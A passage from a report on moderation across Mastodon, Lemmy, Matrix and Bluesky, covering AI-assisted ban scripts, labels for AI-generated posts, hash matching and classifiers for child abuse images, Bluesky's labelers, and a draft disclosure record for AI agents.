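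The operators also disagreed about whether to train a model on a server's past decisions. One wanted to, while another thought it would violate people's privacy. Several said that members should be told about any such tool in advance and have time to leave. The researchers asked about imagined tools, so these answers are better evidence of what operators would tolerate than of what works.

A dispute in May 2026 showed how quickly practice could exceed those limits. On 4 May someone wrote in a fediverse discussion forum that several popular servers were using a script to decide whom to ban. The script reportedly sent a user's comment history to OpenAI's GPT-5.3-mini and asked it to find evidence of a particular political ideology. The writer withheld the names of the servers and the ideology to give the operators time to explain themselves. Readers therefore had to take the account largely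 on trust.

Besides the use of AI, there were objections that the operators had not told their users, who had no chance to refuse, and that the request was slanted. A model asked for evidence of an ideology will probably report more of it than one asked for a neutral summary. The writer also wondered whether private messages had gone to OpenAI, how long anyone kept the results, and whether European data protection law allowed it.

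Moving to another server would not fully protect someone who objected, because any server that holds copies of her public comments can send them to a model, even one she has never heard of. One reply suggested a defence that doesn't require reading anyone's opinions. New members could start with a low limit on posts and gain privileges as they take part, as they do on forums that run the Discourse software.

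### Readers and PieFed's label

The same networks also have to decide how to handle AI-generated posts from genuine members. In *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who use Mastodon, Bluesky or both about seven possible uses of generative AI, from correcting a post's spelling to choosing what appears in a feed. Few interviewees were for or against AI as a whole, although public arguments on these networks tend to be.

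Participants were generally more comfortable with a model that shortened a post or corrected its grammar than with one that wrote the post from notes or drew a picture to go with it, because writing and drawing could stray further from what the person meant. Several welcomed translation and image descriptions, which let more people take part. It also mattered who ran the model. One person accepted a small model on a local machine but not a service such as ChatGPT, particularly if it had access to private messages. Twelve of the 20 participants had technical experience on these networks, so this small sample may not reflect what most users think.

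People mostly wanted posters to disclose generated images. One suggested doing this in the profile or in the image's alt text, the written description that blind users rely on. Both would work today without software changes, because servers already pass profiles and alt text to one another, but readers could not easily use them to filter posts.

PieFed's developers added a label for AI-generated posts in version 1.4. A post's author or a moderator can apply it. By default, readers then see a small badge beside the title, and they can choose to hide labeled posts entirely. Moderators can also mark a whole community, which labels everything posted there. Lemmy communities had no equivalent setting when the label appeared, so a PieFed operator can mark them by hand for the people on that server. Someone who reads the same post through Lemmy gets neither the badge nor the filter.

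Mastodon has an older signal that does travel between servers, a mark that owners can put on automated accounts. It describes the account and not the post, so a bot that publishes rainfall measurements should carry it, while a person who uploads generated photographs by hand need not. For other programs to show PieFed's label, their developers would have to adopt the same field, which they could agree on through a Fediverse Enhancement Proposal. Even then, the label would depend on authors admitting they used AI or moderators noticing it, and neither is likely with the applicants Kingsbury described.

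### Many small moderators, or shared tools

Rozenshtein thinks that moderation by many small servers is the fediverse's main strength. In his view, a platform cannot apply one set of rules to a huge and varied public without angering many people. The fediverse gives up the single set of rules and lets each community decide for itself. A user who dislikes the result can move to another server and take her followers, though not her old posts. He calls this "content-moderation subsidiarity", after the political principle that decisions belong at the lowest level capable of making them.

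He makes this case mainly for speech that people disagree about. He calls it an open question whether small servers can cope with spam and criminal material, which almost nobody defends. He is hopeful because servers could share automated scanning, governments can still act against whoever runs a server, and the network could consolidate if it had to, as email did around Google and Microsoft. In November 2026 the FBI took such action, seizing the domain of a Mastodon server that hosted explicit and potentially illegal content, according to IFTAS's *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain* (2026).

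Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, and his co-author Samantha Lai are less hopeful. They compared the moderation tools of large platforms and decentralised ones, and interviewed 32 people who build, run or study decentralised platforms. They found the decentralised networks worse equipped on most counts, which they attributed to missing technology and the lack of lasting funding for safety work. Twitter's staff could look for patterns across every account, but a Mastodon operator sees only their own server's logs, which is why 14 propaganda accounts on each of 180 servers are so hard to recognise.

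Lai and Roth (2024) answer Rozenshtein's comparison with email in *Online Safety and the “Great Decentralization”*. They argue that if fighting spam pushes a network towards centralisation anyway, the important question is what kind. They would rather have shared tools and a paid team of analysts, outside any one company, than see users retreat to whichever firm can afford moderators. Communities would still set their own rules on politics or nudity.

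The two sides differ more about who should pay for a spam filter than about who should judge a political argument. The October response suggests that volunteers can coordinate well against an obvious attack, as Rozenshtein hoped. But the forum and the tool behind that response did not survive IFTAS's loss of funding, which supports Lai and Roth. The services that shared their financial accounts with IFTAS were short by only about $7,500 a month in total, although that leaves out the moderators' mostly unpaid time.

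IFTAS now favours a third course, which it calls consent-based federation. At present a new server can exchange posts with almost every other server until somebody blocks it. Under IFTAS's proposal, other servers could find the new server but would not connect to it until they had approved it. This would stop spammers from using fresh servers of their own, though not from applying for accounts on approved ones. It would also burden honest newcomers, who could still start a server but, like people who run small mail servers, would depend on established operators to let their messages through.

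## Illegal sexual images on volunteer-run servers

An operator can take a day to decide what to do about spam or propaganda, but not about sexual images of children, which hotlines and police call child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Possessing such an image is a crime in most countries, and a federated server can end up storing one even if nobody with an account there posted it.

### Copies the operator never asked for

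When a user follows an account on another server, the user's own Mastodon server receives copies of that account's posts, including the pictures. According to Stanford's *Common Abuses on Mastodon*, the pictures stay for as long as the operator's storage settings allow, and the posts also appear in a feed that other people on the server see. Following one account can therefore put an illegal file on a disk that a volunteer rents. Defederating from servers that tolerate such material helps, but the file may also come from a single bad account on a well-run server.

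Users report posts that upset them, but people who exchange abuse images in direct messages don't report one another, so the operator may never find out. Other people upload abuse images to attack the operator. IFTAS's *Content Classification System Post Mortem* (2025) mentions several cases in which people uploaded them to traumatise moderators, or to report the server to the police straight afterwards. IFTAS compares this to swatting, a hoax emergency call that sends armed officers to somebody's home.

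Large platforms have lawyers and trained reviewers to deal with illegal sexual images. A volunteer running a server usually has neither, and cannot lawfully keep a collection of abuse images to compare new files with.

### How hash matching works

Hash matching lets a server recognise an illegal file without holding a copy of it. Hotlines such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection have permission to examine reported images. Once a hotline analyst confirms that an image is illegal, software calculates a hash, a short string of characters that identifies the file, and adds it to a list.

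When somebody uploads a picture to a server that uses the list, the server or a service working for it calculates the picture's hash and looks for it on the list. If the hash matches, the server can block the upload. A trained person may then check the picture before reporting it to NCMEC or another authority.

Exact hashes change completely if the file changes at all. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2021) points out that the compression most sites apply to uploads is enough to produce a different hash. Cleanfeed's text fingerprint on Usenet had the same weakness. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, record roughly how a picture looks, so a resized copy gets nearly the same hash as the original. The software measures how far two hashes differ and treats a small difference as a match. This finds many more copies than exact hashing does, but it occasionally matches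 unrelated pictures.

Hotlines restrict who may hold the lists because a leaked list could help offenders. Small operators therefore normally rely on an approved service to make the comparison. IFTAS (2023) described three: Safer, a commercial product that IFTAS planned to run for operators; Shield, from the Canadian Centre; and 3-is, aimed at European hosts.

A newly generated image is not on any list, because no analyst has seen it. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that if its analysts later find the image and judge that people could not distinguish it from a photograph, UK law treats it as one, and they add it to their list. Matching then works as well on copies of that image as on copies of photographs, but it still misses each newly generated one.

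### What researchers have counted

The best-known measurement of the fediverse is Thiel and DiResta's *Child Safety on Federated Social Media* (2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory study. They examined the 25 Mastodon servers with the most users and ran the media through PhotoDNA and Google's SafeSearch, which rates how explicit a picture is (Euronews, 2023). Over two days, they found 112 matches with known abuse images in about 325,000 posts (SiliconANGLE, *Stanford researchers sound alarm on Mastodon’s significant child sexual abuse material problem*, 2023). Most came from one server, though copies had reached others. Hashtags associated with the trade in such images appeared on 713 posts with media and 1,217 without.

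Stanford Internet Observatory researchers reported the matches to NCMEC. In *Addressing Child Exploitation on Federated Social Media*, they partly blamed the available tools, which were built for centrally managed services.

IFTAS made a longer count with its own scanning service, which checked media for eight servers over 26 weeks ending in early 2025. The servers had about 450,000 accounts, 30,000 of them active each month. IFTAS received 3.9 million posts with 1.86 million media files. After human review, it reported 80 of the files to NCMEC, or about 4.3 per 100,000.

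Counted by posts, as in the Stanford figures, the rate is about 2 per 100,000, compared with Stanford's 34 per 100,000 in 2023. The difference is probably due more to the samples than to any improvement. The operators of the eight servers had volunteered them for scanning, and IFTAS expects the rate to be higher on servers whose operators don't care. IFTAS estimated that the whole network held many tens of thousands of copies of known images. Applying the pilot's rate to the 1.6 billion posts IFTAS cites gives about 33,000.

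None of the 80 files was AI-generated. This is weak evidence of how common generated images were, because hash matching finds only images that a hotline has already assessed.

Hotlines are finding many more illegal AI-generated images. The IWF assessed 6,310 as illegal in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The monthly rate was therefore about 2.8 times as high. (The IWF's own page gives a slightly higher total of 4,586 for 2025.) The number of AI-generated videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. These totals depend partly on where analysts look, and they cover the internet generally, so they don't show how much reaches volunteer-run servers.

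The IWF wants a law requiring companies to build AI systems that cannot produce child sexual abuse images, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Such a law would aim to prevent the images before any server operator was involved, but it would be hard to apply to models that people already run on their own computers.

### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier is an AI model that estimates from the image itself whether it shows abuse, so it can flag images that no hotline has seen. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released one that also estimates whether an image is AI-generated. NCMEC helped to train and evaluate the model, which is free to organisations OpenAI approves.

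OpenAI estimated that its free classifier for child sexual abuse material would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). At fal, a company that runs image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. The remaining 28% probably include innocent pictures, though some may have been abuse images already known.

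A company whose tools attract people trying to make such images will see far more of them than a server for gardeners. Almost every picture on the gardeners' server is innocent, so even a low error rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a classifier had checked the 1.86 million files in the IFTAS pilot, found all 80 known illegal ones and wrongly flagged one innocent file in every 1,000. It would have raised about 1,860 false alarms, and only about one flag in 24 would have been correct. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one file in 23,000. New illegal images that the hash lists missed would raise the share of correct flags somewhat, but nobody knows how many there were.

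When a classifier wrongly flags a private picture, perhaps one of a parent's own child in the bath, a stranger has to look at it to catch the mistake. If the operator skips that check, an innocent parent may lose an account or face a police inquiry. Classifiers also miss illegal images. Researchers at the University of Bristol found that detection tools often perform worse for victims from underrepresented backgrounds, according to Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind*.

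There is little independent evidence on how accurate these tools are. On 10 November 2026 the non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) announced research into their gaps, led by Rebecca Portnoff. The research should also produce a guide to evaluating the tools.

### Who does the checking

Lemmy operators first tried to manage without the hotlines. In August 2023 someone posted abuse images in a large Lemmy community, and federation copied them to other servers. One operator responded by writing a filter that became fedi-safety, an open-source program that uses an image model to flag suspicious pictures on a server and can delete them. Volunteers can run it without anyone's approval and without having to look at the pictures. But if nobody looks, nobody will notice when it deletes an innocent picture or report the person who uploaded an illegal one.

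The IFTAS service, which had its first classifier running by October 2024, handled the whole task for participating servers. Each server notified IFTAS of new posts. IFTAS fetched the media, compared the hashes with several lists and had a person review every match. It then reported illegal files to NCMEC, stored the evidence for the police and told the server's operator. It filed 53 reports in 26 weeks. The hotlines' lists were far more effective than those of commercial suppliers, which also caused most of the handful of false matches. IFTAS chose not to report matched files that its reviewers found too difficult to classify.

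The service ended with the IFTAS cutbacks of March 2025, when the organisation also stopped most of its work on legal guidance for operators. Its projected budget was $1.2 million, of which grants might have covered $300,000, according to We Distribute's *IFTAS is In a Funding Crisis*. IFTAS kept the code and said it would restart the service if it could. It suggested that operators ask their web hosts to do the scanning, or use the free scanning that the internet company Cloudflare offers its customers.

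The IWF offered another possible replacement that July. Its Image Intercept tool compares uploads with the IWF's list of known images and blocks any match before the server stores it. In *IWF Offers Fediverse a Way to Block CSAM* (2025), IFTAS welcomed the tool but was still checking whether it would work with Mastodon and similar programs, and what it would cost a volunteer. A check on uploads would also have to cover images that arrive from other servers, since many of them spread through federation.

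ROOST, which launched in February 2025 with $28 million, offers the most complete set of free tools. Its main program for this purpose is Coop, which organisations install on their own machines. Coop connects to hash lists and classifiers, queues flagged images for review and sends reports to NCMEC. It can also blur images and show them in grey to protect reviewers, according to ROOST's *Meet Coop v0*. Version 1.0 came out in 2026, and since 16 November Coop has also supported OpenAI's classifier. Organisations can get the classifier free only if they can review and report flagged images. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), Coop is the only free tool that does both.

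Coop replaces the software that IFTAS ran but not the people, so a volunteer who installs it still has to look at the flagged pictures or find someone who can. The two users described in ROOST's *Coop 1.0* are much bigger than a typical Mastodon server. One serves tens of millions of people and estimates that Coop cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%. The other, the messaging platform Kyodo, has carried more than 150 million messages.

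ROOST has been courting smaller projects. Blaede (2026), in *T&S Across the Fediverse*, writes that fediverse developers received it enthusiastically at a conference that summer. But as of May 2026 ROOST had not yet hired any full-time engineers for its development team. Coop may be most likely to reach small servers through the hosting companies that run many of them, if those companies are willing to pay for reviewers.

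### Matrix rooms and their policy servers

Matrix, an open protocol for group chat, has tried moving the check earlier. Every server with a member in a Matrix room keeps its own copy of the conversation, so an image posted in a busy room can reach hundreds of servers within seconds. Moderation bots can remove the image only after it arrives.

Under the newer arrangement, a room's administrators can choose a policy server. Each participating server requests a verdict from the policy server before showing a message to its users. If the verdict is "spam", the sender's server returns an error and other servers that receive the message don't display it, as *Let's Talk About Policy Servers* (2025) explains. The Matrix.org Foundation, which maintains the protocol, introduced the idea as an experiment in *Introducing policy servers* (2025) and expected many rooms not to need one.

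In July 2025, developers of one Matrix server program knew of only two policy servers in use. The Foundation has since published the code for its own policy server, *policyserv*. Communities can run a copy or use the Foundation's. Slides from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, describe policy servers as a proactive measure alongside the older bots.

In the original design, a server could ignore the policy server and show the message anyway. In *MSC4416*, Foundation developer turt2live (2026) has proposed letting a room require the policy server's signature on messages, which would make that server's approval compulsory.

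A compulsory check would suit abuse images better than spam, because nobody in the room has a legitimate reason to receive them. But a policy server only passes on a decision, so it would need a hash list or classifier to recognise such an image. It also cannot inspect images in an end-to-end encrypted room, where only the participants can read what is sent. If most rooms use the Foundation's policy server, its mistakes will affect all of them, though any room can choose a different server or none.

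### When the victim is an adult

Sexual deepfakes of adults need different treatment because the offence usually lies in the lack of consent, which isn't visible in the picture. A classifier can estimate whether an image is explicit and perhaps whether a model made it, but an image can be both and still be legal, since an actor may have agreed to a generated scene. Usually only the person depicted can tell an operator that they didn't consent, so moderation starts with their report.

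Suppose a woman with an account on one Mastodon server finds a fake sexual image of herself posted on another. Her report goes to her own server's operator, who can delete the copy there. Mastodon also lets her forward the report anonymously to the server where the image was posted. If the operator there deletes the original, most other copies should disappear too.

If the operator ignores her request, the victim has to work out which other servers hold a copy and ask each operator separately. Each has its own rules and its own way of taking reports. Kalidindi (2025) points out in *Moderating Cross-Platform and Cross-Instance Abuse on Decentralized Networks* that she may have to report the same image to the same server twice if it has no rule against reposting. A fresh upload from another account has no technical link to the first post, so it stays up when the original is deleted. Kalidindi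 wants a standard way of reporting across servers but accepts that removing every copy may not be possible. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives victims a legal right to demand removal, but each service has to act only on its own copies.

Victims could avoid some of this repetition if operators shared hashes of reported images. British children can already use a service of this kind, Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may not have involved AI. For adults, StopNCII calculates the hash on the victim's own device and sends only the hash to participating companies.

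Volunteer-run servers are poorly equipped to use either. Lai and Roth found in 2024 that most federated platforms had no means of matching media. Adult images also raise a trust problem that lists of images of children largely avoid. An analyst can usually see that a picture shows a child, but nobody can tell from a picture whether an adult consented to it. Someone could submit a lawful photograph just to suppress it, and an operator who received only its hash could not check whether it was lawful.

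## Bluesky and the AT Protocol: labels from many moderators

On Mastodon, the person who runs a server both stores its members' posts and decides what those members can see. Bluesky, a social network that resembles X, runs on the AT Protocol (Authenticated Transfer Protocol), which separates these jobs. One organisation can store a user's posts while others judge them, and readers can choose whose judgments to apply.

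### A market of filters

Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, set out the idea behind this design in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Protocols, Not Platforms* (2019). Like Rozenshtein, he thought no single company's rules could satisfy a huge public. He wanted social networks to become open protocols on which many organisations would offer competing filters. A reader could choose a filter from a civil liberties group, a political party or a newspaper, adjust it, and drop it if it worked badly. Researchers call these independent filters middleware because they sit between the network and the reader.

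That December Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, announced that he would hire an independent team called Bluesky to explore rebuilding Twitter as a protocol. Masnick (2019) wrote in the magazine *Reason* that Dorsey had cited the essay. The team became a separate company, Bluesky Social, which opened its network to the public in February 2024.

Masnick's case is strongest for material that people disagree about. He used the example of Alex Jones, whose podcast several directories dropped in 2018. With a choice of filters, people who distrusted Jones would have screened him out much earlier, and his supporters could have kept listening. Jones would have lost most of his reach without any company silencing him.

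Masnick himself raised several objections, including that protocols are hard to make money from. For example, much of the internet relied on the security software OpenSSL when it was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time worker. He suggested that filter providers could charge subscriptions, sell advertising that did not depend on personal data, or issue a cryptocurrency that gained value as the network grew.

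Money has been a problem for Bluesky's labelers, the services that publish labels about posts and accounts for apps to act on. Starting one takes little more than some server space, a domain name and programming, according to *Drew McArthur, from PMsky, gives a talk at ATmosphere Conference 2025*. Staffing it is the expensive part. Bluesky's *Labeling Services Microgrants* supported some of the first labelers, but the company stopped accepting applications in 2025. Keller, Husovec and Knodel (2025) told the company in *Bluesky Community Guidelines Input* that independent moderation would flourish more easily if it did not depend on certain costly work. In *AT Moderation Architecture*, Bluesky engineer Bryan Newbold expects moderation services to be the hardest part of the network to sustain, in both people and money. He thinks commercial apps should support them.

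Filters also raise a privacy problem because they need access to the posts they filter. Masnick imagined that people would keep their data in encrypted stores and decide which services could open them. Bluesky avoided the problem by making posts public, so a labeler reads only what anyone can read. A labeler does not learn who subscribes to it, although the services that deliver a user's feed can work that out.

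People may also not bother to choose. Masnick admitted that most users do not want to fiddle with settings, and hoped they would pick a ready-made filter from someone they trusted. In WebPurify's *Aaron Rodericks of Bluesky on why decentralized content moderation isn't easier* (2026), Rodericks, who runs trust and safety at Bluesky, said that people "would like a single neck to choke", meaning that many would rather have one person to blame, in this case him.

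Masnick's reply on criminal material was his weakest. He expected the police to handle it as they do now, helped by software that scanned the open network. A filter can hide an image of child abuse from some readers, but the image stays online. Bluesky accepts that filters are not enough for such material and removes it from all its own systems.

### Who controls each part

Every Bluesky account has a permanent identifier, which a shared directory links to the server that stores its posts. A user can therefore move to another server and keep her posts and followers. Newbold describes what the operator of each part of the network can do:

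| Part | Job | What its operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data server | Stores a user's posts, likes and follows | Suspend the account or block a media file, but not remove a single post |
| Relay | Gathers new posts from all the servers into one public stream, the "firehose" | Stop passing on an account's posts, or refuse a whole server |
| App view | Indexes the stream and supplies apps with feeds | Withhold a post or account from every app that uses it, or ignore a labeler |
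| Client | Shows the feed to the reader | Choose which labelers are on by default or compulsory |
| Labeler | Judges posts and accounts | Publish labels |

Bluesky deliberately kept moderation separate from the data servers. It argues that a ban by one server might have only a short-term effect, since the user could move to another, and that people who understand a community may not know how to run a server.

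### One label, from labeler to screen

Suppose Nadia posts an AI-generated photograph of a flood that never happened. Her data server stores it, and the relay adds it to the firehose. Tom subscribes to a labeler that marks AI images. He doubts the picture and sends the labeler a private report.

A moderator at the labeler agrees with him. The labeler publishes a record with its own identifier, the address of Nadia's post and the name of the label. It signs the record with its cryptographic key so that others can check who issued it. The post does not change. The app view, which subscribes to the labelers it knows of, stores a copy of the label. When Tom's app next requests his feed, it lists his labelers, and the app view sends Nadia's post with their labels attached.

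Tom's app then applies his setting for that label. "Hide" removes the post from his feed. "Warn" covers it with a notice that he can click through. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Ignore" leaves the post in full view with a small badge. The labeler recommends a default, which Tom can change.

Priya reads the same post in an app that does not use this labeler. The label is still public, but Nadia's flood image looks to Priya like any other news photograph. The app view could also refuse to carry the labeler, which would cut it off from every app that depends on that app view. An independent labeler therefore needs the cooperation of at least two other parties before its labels reach a reader.

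### What readers cannot switch off

Users of Bluesky's own app can add other labelers, but they cannot unsubscribe from the company's moderation service. They can change how the app treats many of the company's labels. By default, it hides posts labelled as pornography, spam, threats or rudeness, and puts a warning on graphic violence. Labels that start with an exclamation mark, such as "!hide" and "!takedown", are instructions to the app, and users cannot change how it treats them.

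Bluesky also runs labelers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil, which apply to anyone who connects from those countries. They exist to satisfy national authorities, and readers cannot adjust them. Singh and colleagues counted 115 labels from these labelers in 2025: 68 from Germany's, 31 from Turkey's, 16 from Brazil's and none from India's or Russia's. *Bluesky, censorship and country-based moderation* explains that an account that does not subscribe to a country's labeler still sees the posts it hides, so the restriction depends on the app.

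Account takedowns go further. Bluesky can suspend Nadia's account if it is on one of the company's data servers, and other services are then supposed to stop showing her posts too. If she keeps her account on her own server, Bluesky can only label it for removal, refuse to relay it and withhold it from apps that use its app view. Other apps and relays can still carry her posts.

In its 2025 transparency report, Bluesky (2026) counted 16.49 million labels, three times as many as in 2024, and 2.45 million takedowns, including 2.08 million accounts. Automated systems applied 95% of the labels. Singh and colleagues found a higher count of 18.3 million labels in the public stream, probably because their figure includes takedown labels.

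That November, Bluesky introduced strikes, which begin with warnings, progress to suspensions of one to seven days, and end in a permanent ban. A beta "moderation inbox" now shows users their strikes and what happened to their reports, according to *Bluesky now has a dedicated 'moderation inbox'* (Campbell, 2026).

Bluesky has also tried ranking replies instead of removing them. In October 2025 it began to put replies that seemed toxic, spammy or off-topic behind an extra click. Daily reports of antisocial behaviour fell by about 79%, but this may only be because fewer people saw the replies.

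### How accurate the labels are

Because Bluesky publishes its labels, outsiders can check them. Singh and colleagues judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful or sexual and agreed with 83.7% of the decisions. They agreed with every pornography label they checked, but with only 51% of the "rude" ones. Nearly all the "rude" posts were replies, which the researchers read without the rest of the conversation, so they may have been wrong in some of the disagreements.

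They then judged 1,000 posts chosen at random from 2025 and found 27 that deserved a label. Bluesky had labelled six of them, or 22%, though with a sample this small the true share could plausibly be from 11% to 41%. All six had the kind of label that software applies. Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 posts that needed a person's judgment, such as insults and threats, because its moderators mostly see what users report.

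The two kinds of label also differ greatly in speed. The median delay between a post and its label was 5.5 seconds for pornography, 8.4 days for "rude" and 10.8 days for "threat". A generated nude therefore gets a label as quickly as a photographed one. Generated text that insults or threatens somebody gets a label only after a person reports it and a moderator reads it, and by then the author could have posted thousands more.

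The automatic labels depend on the company Hive, which scores each picture for about a hundred visual features. Bluesky's software turns some of those scores into labels by fixed rules. For example, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more produces the self-harm label.

To see what the rules miss, Singh and colleagues took 336 labelled pictures and found the most similar unlabelled picture for each. They judged 36 of the unlabelled pictures harmful. In 22 cases Hive's scores had fallen just short of the threshold, and in the other 14 Hive had detected something Bluesky had no rule for. Lower thresholds would catch more harmful pictures but also produce more false alarms. Users upload about half a million posts a day with pictures or video, so Bluesky calculates that a 1% error rate would affect up to 5,000 of them.

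Other researchers have used these labels to test whether AI could take over the slower work. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tests language models that anyone can download by comparing their labels with the "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" labels from Bluesky's moderators. A model that matched the moderators exactly would get a perfect score, even though Singh and colleagues would have disagreed with about half of its "rude" labels.

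### Marking generated content

In interviews, Bluesky and Mastodon users mostly wanted people to disclose generated images, but none of the 13 labels that Singh and colleagues collected from Bluesky's service identifies an image as generated. The company's labels describe the harm in a post, whether or not its content is AI-generated. Posts labelled as pornography, for example, included both generated pictures and photographs of real people.

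Some independent labelers identify content made with AI. One of them, AI Imagery Labeler, has a handbook that covers any image AI created or modified, but not abstract art that an artist made with ordinary algorithms. Its label is meant to be neutral, like a label for nudity, and not a criticism of the person who posted the image. Moderators stay anonymous and pass reports of spam or illegal images to Bluesky.

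They decide by eye, with training but currently without detection software. That must have become harder as image generators improved. The definition is also so broad that, read literally, it covers the kind of minor edit that led Meta to reword its label.

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for this labeler, and outsiders cannot count its subscribers because labeler subscriptions are private. Singh and colleagues left independent labelers to later research. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) reports 62 labelers on 1 May 2024, and 307 were active in April 2025. These totals do not show how many of the original 62 survived.

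Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026) found in *Open or Blocked Skies?* that independent labelers had issued 34.5 million labels by April 2025, nearly three times as many as Bluesky's own services. But an independent label affects only people who subscribe to the labeler that issued it. Large labelers also have to limit what they take on. Skywatch Blue marks accounts in known high-volume spam campaigns, but tells users that it lacks the resources to handle scams or most non-English posts.

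Blocklists are easier to study because subscriptions to them are public. Anyone can make a list of accounts, and Bluesky blocks everyone on it for each subscriber, including accounts the owner adds later. Sokoto and colleagues examined the 15 most popular lists and found four devoted to AI-generated content, cryptocurrency promotion or Nazi symbols. Together they had 230,107 subscribers, or under 0.7% of accounts. The share among regular users would be higher, since many accounts are inactive.

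A blocklist is less precise than a label because it blocks everything an account posts. A painter who once shared a generated sketch also loses the list's users as readers of her paintings. Blocking doesn't reduce how much the account publishes, either. In Sokoto and colleagues' data, people who had been blocked often posted more afterwards and gained followers.

Only 2.5% of accounts subscribed to any blocklist. The 100 most popular lists, made by 79 people, reached two-thirds of those subscribers, although Masnick had hoped that competing filters would spread power widely. Some anti-spam lists included accounts that had never posted anything. A mistake by one of those 79 people can cut someone off from many thousands of readers, and the blocked user is not notified.

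### Bluesky's rules on synthetic media and bots

Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025) forbid sexual images of a real person without consent, including synthetic or digitally altered ones, and the promotion of tools for making them. They also forbid any sexual depiction of a minor, whether real or generated. Other adult material is allowed but must carry the right label, even if it is fictional. Their general ban on content meant to deceive would cover Nadia's flood if she wanted people to believe it.

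These rules apply only to Bluesky's own service. Someone who uses another company's app on the AT Protocol is subject to that company's terms.

In 2025 Bluesky users filed nearly ten million reports, including 2,020 of deepfakes, 14,680 of impersonation and 62,770 of bot accounts. These three numbers are low partly because Bluesky added most of its detailed reporting categories late in the year, so many earlier reports on the same subjects probably went into broader ones.

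Bluesky looks for bots mainly through their behaviour, such as accounts that act together or match earlier attacks. In 2025 it removed 3,619 accounts for suspected influence operations, most of which it linked to foreign states. Some used generated media, and others posted on a different network and reached Bluesky through a bridge. Bluesky could find these accounts without proving that AI had made any particular post.

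### A disclosure record for AI agents

Some AI agents, programs that read and post with little supervision, openly disclose that they are AI, usually in profile text that other software cannot reliably interpret. *AI Agent Disclosure for ATProto*, a draft by penny.hailey.at, proposed a standard record instead. That account belongs to an AI agent with a named human operator, and the draft builds on a record that another agent's account was already using.

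Each agent's account would store one record in a fixed place among its public data. The record would have to state that the account is an AI, name the person or organisation responsible, and list what the agent can do, such as posting or following people. The draft also recommends including the underlying model and the agent's purpose, limits and level of autonomy. "Supervised" means that a person approves every action, "semi-autonomous" that the agent acts alone within set boundaries, and "autonomous" that people seldom intervene.

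An app could check for the record when displaying an account, then show a badge or hide the agent's replies. A feed could list every self-declared agent. Neither would need a labeler, which is listed as an advantage in the proposal. Like Mastodon's mark for automated accounts, the disclosure record would describe the account, whereas the signed records that some cameras produce describe a single file.

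Like the disclosure tag for podcasts, the record relies on good faith, and the proposal aims only to let honest agents stand out. The draft also has the agent's account name its operator without requiring the operator to confirm it, so a spammer could name an innocent person. A matching record in the operator's own account would solve this. Labelers could then check the declarations and mark the false ones, though they would still have to find the agents that declare nothing.

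### How much of the network Bluesky runs

According to Bluesky's transparency report, independent operators run most of the thousands of personal data servers now in the network. But *Bluesky, decentralisation, and the distribution of power* estimates that over 99% of users rely only on infrastructure that Bluesky owns. Other apps had a few thousand users at most, and most of those apps used Bluesky's relay because it was free.

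One common measure of concentration is the Shannon index, which Belshaw, in *Are we decentralised yet?*, describes. If pᵢ is the share of accounts on host i, then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … )

The measure counts all of Bluesky's servers as one host. If that host has 99% of accounts and 2,000 other servers share the rest equally, H is about 0.13, compared with 2.3 for ten hosts of equal size. Raising e to the power of H gives the number of equal hosts that would be just as concentrated, about 1.1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

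People can use the network without the company. *Bluesky Report* found in 2025 that several public relays and alternative app views existed, and that a few people had stopped using any of Bluesky's infrastructure. Blacksky, which grew out of a community of Black users, has its own relay, data server, moderation service and app. By October 2025 it was also building an app view.

Concentration has clear advantages for controlling abuse. Bluesky scans every picture users upload to it, and can remove an abusive account for almost everyone in one step. It made 30,236 takedowns for child safety in 2025, nearly all after human review. On Mastodon, IFTAS had to report a propaganda network's accounts server by server. Bluesky also handles direct messages, which independent labelers cannot read. In 2024 these messages ran through a single service without end-to-end encryption (Willison 2024, *22nd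 November 2024*).

The same concentration makes Bluesky an obvious target for governments. It received 1,470 legal requests in 2025, up from 238 the year before, though most were for user data and only 196 were for removals. Hingle (2025), in *'Composable Moderation' May Protect Bluesky from Political Pressure*, considers what would happen if the company enforced its rules against a Trump administration account. A label would affect how the account appeared in Bluesky's app, but other apps could show it normally. Hingle thinks this would weaken the case for pressuring one company. But as long as more than 99% of users are on Bluesky's app, an official who wants an account hidden or restored has little reason to approach anyone else.

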